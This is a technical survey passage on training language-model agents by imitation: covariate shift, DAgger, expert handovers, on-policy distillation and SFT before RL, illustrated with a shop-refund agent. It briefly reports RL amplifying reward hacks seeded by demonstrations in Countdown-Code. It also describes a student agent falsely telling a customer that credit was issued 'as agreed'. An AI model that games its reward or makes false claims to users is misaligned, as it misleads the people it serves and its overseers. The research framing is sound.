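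Han compared using more demonstrations with selecting them by quality score. Going from 500 to 1,000 random demonstrations cut the held-out loss by 12.6%, while choosing the 500 with the highest scores cut it by only 0.7%. With 2,000 demonstrations, the benefit of selection grew to 3.6%. Even this gain is doubtful, because the held-out demonstrations were also those with the highest scores. On a random held-out set, models trained on selected and unselected data did equally well.

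Differences between the base models probably explain most of the conflict. GLM-4.5 could already do nearly half of AgencyBench, so a few examples may have been enough to show it how to use abilities it had. Before training, Han's model wrote reports about a bug instead of trying to fix it, and SWE-Master's solved 6.2% of its problems. Xiao and colleagues' own results support this explanation. The 78 demonstrations raised the score of a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0% to 34.3%, still well below GLM-4.5's score before training. Similarly, the model trained on PC Agent-E's 312 human recordings could already operate a computer to some extent.

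The range of tasks also matters. The LIMI demonstrations cover two kinds of work that closely resemble the main test. Software repair involves many different projects and faults, so each new demonstration may show a project or fault that the student has not seen.

Trajectory length explains less. One LIMI demonstration contains far more decisions than a five-step refund, so counting examples understates the collection's size. But LIMI is also small when measured in tokens. Its 78 demonstrations total about 3.3 million tokens, while Han's smallest set, at the average length, would total about 24 million.

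A cleaner experiment would train strong and weak base models on 78, 780 and 7,800 demonstrations from the same collection and test them on tasks unlike any of the examples. Until someone does this, developers can check their own case by training on a quarter, a half and all of the demonstrations they have. If the success rate still rises between half and all, more recordings of the same kind are probably worth buying.

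## Why small errors accumulate, and training on the expert's corrections

More recordings of the same kind won't prepare a student for situations that the expert never gets into. Suppose that the customer's order is number 48213 and the student looks up 48231. The shop's system returns a real order, for a $45 mouse that another customer received ten days ago. An expert would notice that the customer had asked about headphones. But every demonstration began with the right order, so none shows anyone noticing a wrong one. The student may follow the usual steps, see that ten days is within the limit, and refund $45 to a stranger's card.

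*Covariate shift* is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the student meets when it acts on its own. Behaviour cloning makes the student accurate, on average, on histories produced by the expert's actions. In use, the history depends on the student's own actions, so one wrong lookup changes the input to every later step.

A language model can also drift from the expert's histories without making a mistake, because its input includes everything it has written so far. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in software repair. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two students trained to copy it, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt ten problems repeatedly. An embedding model turned the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the team calculated how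 far the students' histories lay from Claude's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of Claude's own attempts stayed close to one another throughout. This distance doesn't distinguish a harmful wrong turn from a different route to the same fix, so the results show that the students drift but don't measure how much harm the drift does.

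### The worst case

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the student's error rate in the expert's histories, averaged over the steps. If each step costs at most 1, the student's expected total cost J satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Over 50 steps with an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can reach 50² × 0.01 = 25. If it grew only in proportion to the number of steps, it would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

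The figure of 25 comes from an extreme case in which the student makes all its errors at the first step and never recovers. An error rate of 1% over 50 steps amounts to half an error per attempt, so this student gets the first step wrong in half of its attempts. It then gets all 50 steps wrong in those attempts, which is 25 wrong steps per attempt on average. If the error rate is 1% at every step and the student still never recovers, the average is about 11. A student that recovers immediately from every error averages 0.5.

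The three cases have the same error rate in the expert's histories, so a developer who measures only that rate can't tell them apart. A student that notices the wrong order and looks up the right one has wasted a single step, while one that refunds the stranger can't easily undo the mistake. Language models probably do better than the worst case, since their pretraining text includes many people finding and correcting mistakes.

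### When the number of steps need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, came to a more favourable conclusion about plain behaviour cloning. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's shortfall in reward is then at most

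8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the student could end up with, a measure of how much it has to learn. The number of steps does not appear.

The argument is about whole attempts rather than single steps. Until the student first departs from what the expert would do, both have the same history. The chance of a departure somewhere in the attempt is therefore the same whether it is measured on the expert's attempts or the student's, and a departure can lower the total reward by no more than R. Training on the log loss, the usual objective in SFT, reduces this chance directly, because it fits the probability of the whole trajectory. A longer trajectory gives the student more places to go wrong, but also more evidence of how the expert acts.

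This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound, which takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues ask how low the error rate will be after n demonstrations. A student with a 1% error rate at every step still has a 39% chance of departing from the expert somewhere in 50 steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Foster and colleagues' result means that reducing this chance to 4% need not take more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one.

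Language model agents fit some of the assumptions well. SFT uses the log loss, and the model chooses every action with the same parameters, which keeps |Π| from growing with the number of steps. The total reward is bounded if a task either succeeds or fails. If each step has its own reward, R grows with T, and the bound grows in proportion.

Other assumptions are harder to meet:

- The student must be able to represent the expert's policy. A model with 4 billion parameters may be unable to match a much larger one however many demonstrations it sees. If even the best available student makes some errors per step, the guarantee for the simplest form of behaviour cloning worsens with the number of steps again.
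- The fast improvement with n requires an expert who always acts the same way. People and language models vary, and the main term then shrinks with √n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.
- A longer task must not require a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues found no loss from length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. When a model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, its shortfall did grow with length, because the expert's own policy became more complex.

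Under the assumptions of the theorem, no method that consults the expert during training can do better than plain imitation for every kind of student. Foster and colleagues still expect consultation to help in particular cases, and they construct one in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A student trained by plain imitation has to learn the hard first action, while one that can ask the expert for help only has to learn the correction. Something similar could happen in the shop if experts search for orders in dozens of ways. Learning to copy their choice of search would take many demonstrations, but learning to check that the result is a pair of headphones would take few.

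### An expert who knows more than the student

Covariate shift would disappear if the student copied the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that would remain. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

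As in the example where the program had the key's location, the student can only learn to guess, here by opening each box half the time. In the recordings, the box the expert opened always held the prize, so once the student has chosen a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake of treating one's own guess as evidence a *self-delusion*.

Let θ be the hidden fact, here the location of the prize. Someone who watches the expert take action a should update their belief to

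P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ)

because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knows. The student's own choice reveals nothing, so its belief should stay at P(θ). Ortega and colleagues write the second case as P(θ | do(a)), where "do" marks an action that the agent itself has chosen. Ordinary next-token prediction handles both cases in the first way.

In the shop, a support worker may have agreed on store credit with the customer by phone. The recording omits the call, so it shows her reading the refund policy, issuing the credit without asking, and later telling the customer that the credit has arrived "as agreed". A student trained on such recordings may issue credit without asking and then write "as agreed" when the customer hasn't agreed to anything.

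Another of the paper's examples shows how the error compounds. Four of five slot machines pay out a quarter of the time, and the fifth pays out three-quarters of the time. The expert knows which one is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that the student tries machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best by three (0.25/0.75). But the student also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). The odds it gives machine 3 therefore double each time it loses. In one of the paper's sample runs, the student chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 turns and won five times.

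More demonstrations do not remove the error, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden fact influenced all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the student act and having an expert who knows the fact supply the right action for the resulting history. The student then learns from histories in which its own actions carry no information about the hidden fact. Where possible, it is simpler to add the missing information to the recording, for example with a note of the phone call. The problem largely goes away when the observations make the hidden fact clear. It should also be small when the teacher is a model that reads exactly what the student reads.

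### DAgger

The standard remedy for covariate shift also requires an expert who responds to the student's own attempts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) named it DAgger, for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first student on the recordings.
2. The student attempts the task. In early rounds, the developer can let the expert choose some of the actions, so that a poor student does not spend the whole attempt stuck.
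3. For every history in the attempt, the expert gives the action that it would take there. After the wrong lookup, the answer is to look up order 48213. Nobody carries this answer out, since the attempt has already continued with the student's action.
4. The developer adds these histories and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new student on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the student that does best in validation.

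Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose for his van, but he had to work out in advance what a driving mistake would look like, whereas DAgger uses the mistakes the student actually makes.

After enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the lowest average error rate that any single policy could have achieved in the histories collected over all the rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can always recover within a step, u is about 1, and 50 steps at a 1% error rate add 0.5 to the cost, plus the constant. But some errors can't be undone, such as sending money to a stranger. In that case u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

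Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. A student that learned only from the person's own laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because the laps were all alike. A student trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the ordinary student had no examples of what to do when it ended up right against one, and often stayed there until time ran out. DAgger's students got stuck too, but the program's moves for getting free were then added to the training data. The best version of DAgger travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250.

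The benefit is smaller when the student's actions have little influence on what it sees next. In a handwriting test, the student's guess at one letter was only a small part of the input for the next. DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%, from 83.6% when training on correct previous letters. A language model agent is much closer to the Mario case, since its own words and their results make up most of its input.

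### Handing over to the expert partway

Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* explains why DAgger is awkward for language models. If the expert is another model, it has to process the history afresh for each answer, because the student wrote the previous step. There is also no way to test whether a single corrected action, such as opening a different file at turn 12, would have led to a working repair.

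Lauffer and colleagues therefore let the expert finish the task. The student begins, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the software switches to the expert. The software rewrites the history in the expert's format, but does not tell the expert that another model wrote the earlier steps. The researchers keep the attempt if the repaired program passes its tests, and they mask the student's steps during training. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert, Claude, then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

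In the larger experiment, the student was a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 2,000 of the Claude trajectories in SWE-smith, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full Claude trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full trajectories | 40.0% |
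| With corrections, student's steps not masked | 31.8% |
| With corrections, repetitive attempts not removed | 36.4% |

Training on fewer than 2,000 trajectories, half of them corrections, worked better than training on 3,000 ordinary ones. Combining the two kinds also worked better than using either alone, perhaps because when the expert takes over late, the correction doesn't show how to begin the task well.

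The advantage over other models is less certain. SWE-smith's own 32-billion-parameter model has a published score of 40.2%, slightly above the best result here, but scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it. At 7 billion parameters, the corrected model solved 20.8%, against a published 15.2% for SWE-smith's model, but it had also trained on more trajectories. The comparisons within the table are more reliable because they start from the same student. Lauffer and colleagues put the relative gain over ordinary imitation at 14% for the small model and 13% for the large one.

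If covariate shift is the problem, training on later handovers should help more, because the student has had longer to drift from the expert's path. Training separately on equal numbers of early, middle and late handovers gave scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The order is as expected, but the early and late scores differ by only eight problems out of 500.

The last row of the table concerns attempts that passed every test but contained loops. The team removed any attempt that repeated an identical action three times in a row, or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row. At 7 billion parameters, these made up 8.5% of the trajectories. Before this training, the student solved 13.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller test. Training raised its score to 17% when the team removed these attempts, but lowered it to 11% when the team left them in. The many nearly identical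 actions in a loop all push the student in the same direction, so a loop has far more influence than its share of the trajectories suggests. Masking the student's steps did not prevent this, because the expert for the small student was SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model, which is itself prone to loops.

### Taking turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. At every turn, the teacher writes the action it would take. The software then carries out either that action or the student's, chosen at random. Either way, the student later trains on the teacher's action. The teacher's turns keep most attempts on course, while the student's turns lead to histories that the teacher alone would not have reached.

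The students were two Qwen3 models, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. In each of five rounds, the models attempted 512 software problems, and the developers discarded attempts that ended without a valid repair to submit. The table compares the results with those from other ways of training the same students.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
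| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successes | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Reinforcement learning hardly helped in this comparison. The version tested made eight attempts at each problem and reinforced the better ones, so it learned nothing from problems where all eight failed. It also used only 293 problems, while the other methods used 2,338.

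The comparison with SFT is not quite fair either. Only 684 of the teacher's attempts passed their tests, so the SFT student had far less data than one that learned from five rounds of 512 attempts. In a separate comparison with matched amounts of data, the smaller student solved 26 of 100 problems with mixing and 19 with SFT, so quantity probably does not explain the whole gap. All the percentages in the table come from 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the rest would not run on the team's system. With that many problems, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. Mixing beats on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger.

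To test this explanation, Li and colleagues also let the smaller student act alone and measured how far its choices differed from those the teacher would have made given the same histories. With SFT, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 later in training, whereas it stayed near 0.10 with mixing. The SFT student was therefore getting worse at imitating the teacher in the situations it reached by acting on its own, as expected under covariate shift.

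However, the student never had full control during training. The teacher's share of the turns began at 100%, fell to 80% and then stayed at 60%. With a 40% chance of acting at each turn, the student takes five turns in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The method therefore shows the student how to recover from one or two mistakes, but hardly ever from a long run of them, such as the 29 turns that Claude had to rescue. The version in which the teacher finishes covers such cases, yet it scored lower. The developers may have found a good compromise, or long rescues may teach less per attempt. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody tested a teacher's share below 60%.

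### Grading the student's own words

In *on-policy distillation*, the student makes the whole attempt and the teacher writes nothing. The teacher model reads the attempt and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version that minimises, at each token, the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

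KL = Σ π_student(x) log [π_student(x) / π_teacher(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens x.

Suppose the student is about to choose the type of refund. It gives "card" a probability of 0.6 and "store credit" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is about 1.15. If the student writes "card", that token gets a score of log(0.05/0.6), or −2.48, and training makes it less likely. If it writes "store credit", the score is log(0.95/0.4), or +0.86, and training makes it more likely. The student gets a score for every token of its own attempt, whereas in RL it often gets one score for the whole attempt.

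On-policy distillation can take much less computing than RL. Thinking Machines Lab used it to match a result that the Qwen3 developers had reported on reasoning tests. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

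A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. A teacher can score higher on tests without meeting the second condition. In one experiment, teachers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same model family were indistinguishable to the student.

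On long tasks, a weak student may go wrong in the first few turns, and the teacher then grades dozens of turns that had no chance of success. Li and colleagues saw this with their smaller student. After about 3,000 training examples, it solved 13 of 100 problems with on-policy distillation and 20 with mixing. Training the student by ordinary imitation first should reduce the problem, since its first attempts would then be good enough to be worth grading.

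### A demonstration in place of a teacher

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can respond to anything the student does. *Self-distillation* meets this need by using the student as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduces a method that uses two copies of the model, only one of which has an expert's demonstration in its input. The copy without the demonstration attempts the task. The other copy then supplies token probabilities for that attempt, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards them.

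In the refund example, the teaching copy would have the five-step trajectory in its context. If the student looks up the wrong order, the demonstration contains no correction, but a capable model can infer from it that the next step should concern a pair of headphones. The demonstration therefore helps even in histories it does not contain. This depends on how well the model can apply an example to a different situation, so a weak model will teach poorly. The teaching copy also has information that the student lacks, such as the 45 days since delivery, and may favour an answer that the student cannot yet work out.

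*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical study, finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT in learning a single task. The stronger argument for self-distillation is that the model forgets less of what it could do before.

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, change the demonstrations instead of the training method. They look for solutions that carry the same information as the expert's but that the student would have been likely to write. If p(x) is the probability that the student writes solution x, and C is the set of solutions equivalent to the expert's, the target is

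p_C(x) ∝ p(x) for x in C, and 0 otherwise

The software cuts the current solution at a random point and prompts the student model, which can see the expert's solution, to rewrite the rest in its own words. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text to which the student assigns high probability. After ten such changes for each portion of the text, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. The team tested this method on small Qwen models.

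| Training | Chemistry | Mathematics | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3% | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| SFT on the expert's solutions | 61.8% | 24.3% | 44.8% |
| Self-distillation | 61.8% | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| SFT on the rewritten solutions | 66.0% | 49.5% | 45.8% |

In chemistry, self-distillation and ordinary SFT performed about equally, in line with the theory. In mathematics, both made the model worse, while SFT on the rewritten solutions did slightly better than RL, which reached 45.7%. Some of imitation's apparent weakness may therefore come from a mismatch between the expert's style and the student's.

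In these tasks the student writes a single answer, so it never has to respond to the result of an action. Rewriting a refund demonstration would change the agent's wording but not the order record it gets back, and would add no example of a wrong lookup. The compute needed for rewriting also grows with the square of the length. At the same settings, rewriting a software repair of 47,000 tokens would take about 640 times as much compute as rewriting the longest solutions here, which had 1,856 tokens.

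### What each method needs from the expert

The choice between these methods often depends on what kind of expert the developer has.

| Method | What the expert supplies | Token probabilities | Could a person do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | Complete demonstrations, in advance | Not needed | Yes |
| DAgger | An action for every history the student reaches, in every round | Not needed | Yes, but slowly for long tasks |
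| Expert corrections | The rest of the task, from one handover | Not needed | Yes |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | An action at every turn, during the attempt | Not needed | Hardly |
| On-policy distillation | A probability for every token the student writes | Needed from the teacher | No |
| Self-distillation | Complete demonstrations, in advance | Needed only from the student | Yes |

On-policy distillation usually requires a teacher whose weights the developer can run, because most companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the probability of an arbitrary token. Methods that need only the teacher's actions also work with closed models, if the terms of use allow it. Getting the probabilities takes little compute, because the teacher can process a finished attempt in one pass. Turn-by-turn mixing takes more, because the teacher has to generate a full answer at every turn, even when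 the software uses the student's action.

Human experts would spend most of their time reading. The driver in the racing game could judge each image at a glance, but someone correcting a software agent has to understand everything it has done so far. If each attempt in Li and colleagues' experiment lasted 40 turns, five rounds of 512 attempts would require about 100,000 answers. At 30 seconds each, those answers would take roughly 850 hours, and the agent would have to wait for each one.

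In a handover, a person reads one history and then does a familiar job. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts in this way but have not tried it. A shop may already have suitable material, since an agent that gets into difficulty often passes the customer to a human colleague. The colleague's work from then on is a correction that starts from a history the agent produced. Such cases would over-represent the mistakes that the agent notices, because nobody takes over when it refunds the wrong customer without realizing it. The developer would also have to check what the colleague knew. If she settled the matter by phone and then issued the credit, the recording would again teach the student to act on an agreement it cannot see.

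## What imitation hands to reinforcement learning

RL can make an action more likely only if the agent already takes that action some of the time. Li and colleagues' small software agents solved only about a tenth of their problems before RL, and RL alone raised their scores by no more than half a point. Most developers therefore start with imitation, so that the agent succeeds often enough for RL to improve it.

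### Comparing attempts at the same task

A common RL method for language models, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the student attempt each task several times. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of eight refund attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. The success has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the student learns nothing from the group.

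When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate per attempt | Groups that teach the student something |
| --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

The first row shows the untrained model, which has a one-in-five chance of choosing acceptably at each of the refund's five steps. If demonstrations raised that chance to 72%, the student would still fail about four refunds in five, but 82% of its groups would be informative. Imitation can therefore be very useful to RL even if it doesn't produce a good agent.

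These figures are upper limits when the success rate is an average over many tasks. A student that always solves a fifth of its tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but none of its groups are informative.

Developers can save compute by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. *WebSailor* (2025), a paper on a family of web-search agents, first removed the questions that a model answered correctly in all eight attempts. During training, it replaced uninformative groups of attempts with copies of informative ones from the same batch, which was two to three times as fast as drawing new questions. But such filtering leaves almost nothing to train on if the student fails nearly every task.

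### Is the first stage necessary?

In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They made the questions difficult by replacing specific details with vague ones, such as "Albert Einstein" with "a famous physicist". OpenAI's o3 needed about 20 tool calls per question. The team first trained the model with SFT on 14,000 of o3's trajectories, then with RL, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried RL without SFT.

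| Test | Before training | RL only | SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (a Chinese equivalent) | 10.4% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Xbench-DS (another search test) | 20.0% | 33.3% | 35.3% |

On BrowseComp, where the model started near zero, leaving out SFT reduced the final score by more than two-thirds. On Xbench-DS, RL alone produced most of the gain. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RL, because the team selected RL questions that the model could answer 25% to 75% of the time *after* SFT. If the RL-only model trained on the same questions, many were probably too hard for it.

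The student also learned from the demonstrations how long to keep searching. With SFT, it made 33.5 tool calls per BrowseComp question, compared with 9.7 after RL alone, and repeated its queries less often. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on demonstrations with fewer than ten calls, the student made 8.8 calls per question and answered 2.8% of the questions. When they trained only on longer demonstrations, it made 37.1 calls and answered 7.1%, but ran out of context on 80% of the questions.

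WebSailor also began with SFT, using correct trajectories with more than five tool calls. It replaced the expert's long-winded reasoning with short explanations written by another model, out of concern that copying the original reasoning would keep the student from developing its own ways of exploring.

A more recent search agent did slightly better without SFT. FactAgent, from *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), answers questions from a local copy of Wikipedia in at most eight rounds. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 34.9% on seven tests before training and 51.2% after RL alone. SFT on 600 demonstrations lowered the base model's score to 32.3%, and RL then raised it to 49.5%. However, training with RL alone sometimes collapsed, and the model wrote garbled commands that the software could not run. This never happened after SFT, so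 the demonstrations made training more reliable but did not improve the final result.

Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. FactAgent made six attempts at each question, and at a success rate of 34.9%, up to 92% of these groups of six would be informative. FactAgent also depended less on complete successes, because its reward gave partial credit for partly correct answers and for finding facts that appeared in successful attempts.

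The demonstrations also came from different sources. FactAgent's came from the untrained model itself, so they could teach it the format but hardly any new skill. InfoAgent's came from o3, which scores 50.9% on BrowseComp. Because the projects differ in both respects, we can't tell which difference mattered more. Training FactAgent on a stronger model's trajectories would help separate the two effects.

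### Choosing the starting checkpoint

A developer who does begin with SFT has to choose which version of the student to pass on to RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that the version with the highest score after SFT is often the wrong choice. They put hundreds of models through SFT and RL on mathematics problems, using over a million GPU hours. Before RL, Llama 3 8B scored about 5% lower when trained once on varied examples than when trained repeatedly on fewer examples. After RL, the model trained on varied examples scored about 6% higher.

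Similarly, models trained for eight passes over the same data scored higher before RL than models trained for two, but lower after it. Some repetition did help, since two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them in most experiments, both before and after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly but left less room for RL to improve them.

Suppose student A solves half of its problems every time and the other half never, while student B solves each problem 40% of the time. A has the higher score, but none of its groups of eight attempts are informative, compared with 98% of B's. Overtraining makes a student more like A, because each pass raises the probability of the recorded solutions and lowers that of all others, until eight attempts at a problem come out nearly the same.

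Kang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in ten attempts give a pass@5 of 78%. In these experiments, the models' ranking by pass@64 closely matched their ranking after RL, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. For the ordinary score, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.78.

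Loss on held-out demonstrations was nearly as good a predictor of performance after RL, but only among models trained on the same collection. This is compatible with the evidence that loss is a poor guide to an agent's success before RL. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues' agents often kept improving while their held-out loss rose, and Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics before RL. Extra passes over the demonstrations may therefore suit an agent that goes straight into use but harm one that will go on to RL.

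The exact numbers may not carry over to agents, because 64 attempts at a long software repair take far more compute than 64 attempts at a mathematics problem. The results also depended on the base model. For Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly raised the score before RL, but most of the SFT datasets left the final score unchanged or lower.

### Keeping untried actions available

Variety can also disappear because there are too few demonstrations. Suppose that when a customer gives no order number, the expert sometimes asks for it and sometimes searches by email address instead. If there are only three recordings of this situation and the expert asks in all of them, a student that matches the recordings exactly will never search by email, so RL will have no successful email searches to reinforce.

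Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that plain behaviour cloning can fail in this way, and propose a remedy. Let T(s) be the number of times that situation s appears in the demonstrations, T(s, a) the number of times that the expert takes action a there, and A the number of possible actions. Plain cloning gives action a the probability T(s, a)/T(s). The alternative is

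[T(s, a) + 1] / [T(s) + A]

The student's action probabilities are an average over all the habits the expert might have, given the recordings and no prior preference among those habits. If there are four possible actions and three recordings that all show the same one, that action gets 57% and each of the others gets 14%. With 300 such recordings, it gets 99%. The student therefore still tries other actions in situations where it has few recordings, and copies the expert closely where it has many. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would make it worse in the situations it knows well.

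The full method mixes these probabilities with those of plain cloning. For robots, whose actions are continuous movements, Wagenmaker and colleagues train many predictors on resampled demonstrations and add noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagree. Before further training, the resulting students succeeded about as often as plain clones on 16 simulated kitchen tasks (23.5% and 22.2%). After 2,000 practice attempts, from which a second model learned to choose the best of several actions the student proposed, success rose to 63.4%, compared with 36.3% for the plain clones. With a real robot arm and ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, the student succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts after practice, and the plain clone in 5 of 20.

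A further test on one simulated task suggested that the benefit came from having more actions to choose from rather than from more informative practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open how much of this would help a language model, and the answer is uncertain. A language model never gives a possible word a probability of exactly zero, and a word cannot be changed by a small amount the way a robot's movement can.

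A wider range of behaviour helps RL only if the reward distinguishes good actions from bad ones. In Countdown-Code, RL greatly amplified the reward hacks that a few demonstrations had introduced.

### New rules and harder tasks

Some researchers have argued that imitation also generalises worse than RL. Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

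| Accuracy under the new rules | Starting model | After further SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The prompt stated the new rules each time, so the model trained by SFT had the information it needed. But Chu and colleagues found that RL also needed some SFT first, to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

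*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the demonstrations. It used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. After SFT on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", models failed when the prompt told them to use numbers instead. When the researchers scored answers to that same prompt by the old commands, the models did almost as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzle, but they had learned to ignore the instruction about which commands to use because it never changed during training.

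Lin and colleagues addressed this by changing the instruction in every example. They replaced the four commands with random words and defined them in the prompt, after which the models could handle commands they had never seen. Adding written reasoning helped the models with larger grids and more boxes. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. In the shop, a developer could likewise vary the limit in the refund policy so that the model can't rely on memorising "30 days".

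The reasoning in those demonstrations came from a model that had already gone through RL on each task. The same is true of the strongest result for SFT so far. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and 12 other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the model's average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

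RL had far more data in that comparison because it made eight attempts at every problem. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, which closed most of the gap. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total, SFT generalised as well as RL. They suggest that the incorrect attempts still contain useful steps. Larger collections also include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. The best mixture beat RL on the other reasoning tasks, but it took 90% of its attempts from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one, so a developer who wants to copy it has to run RL first.

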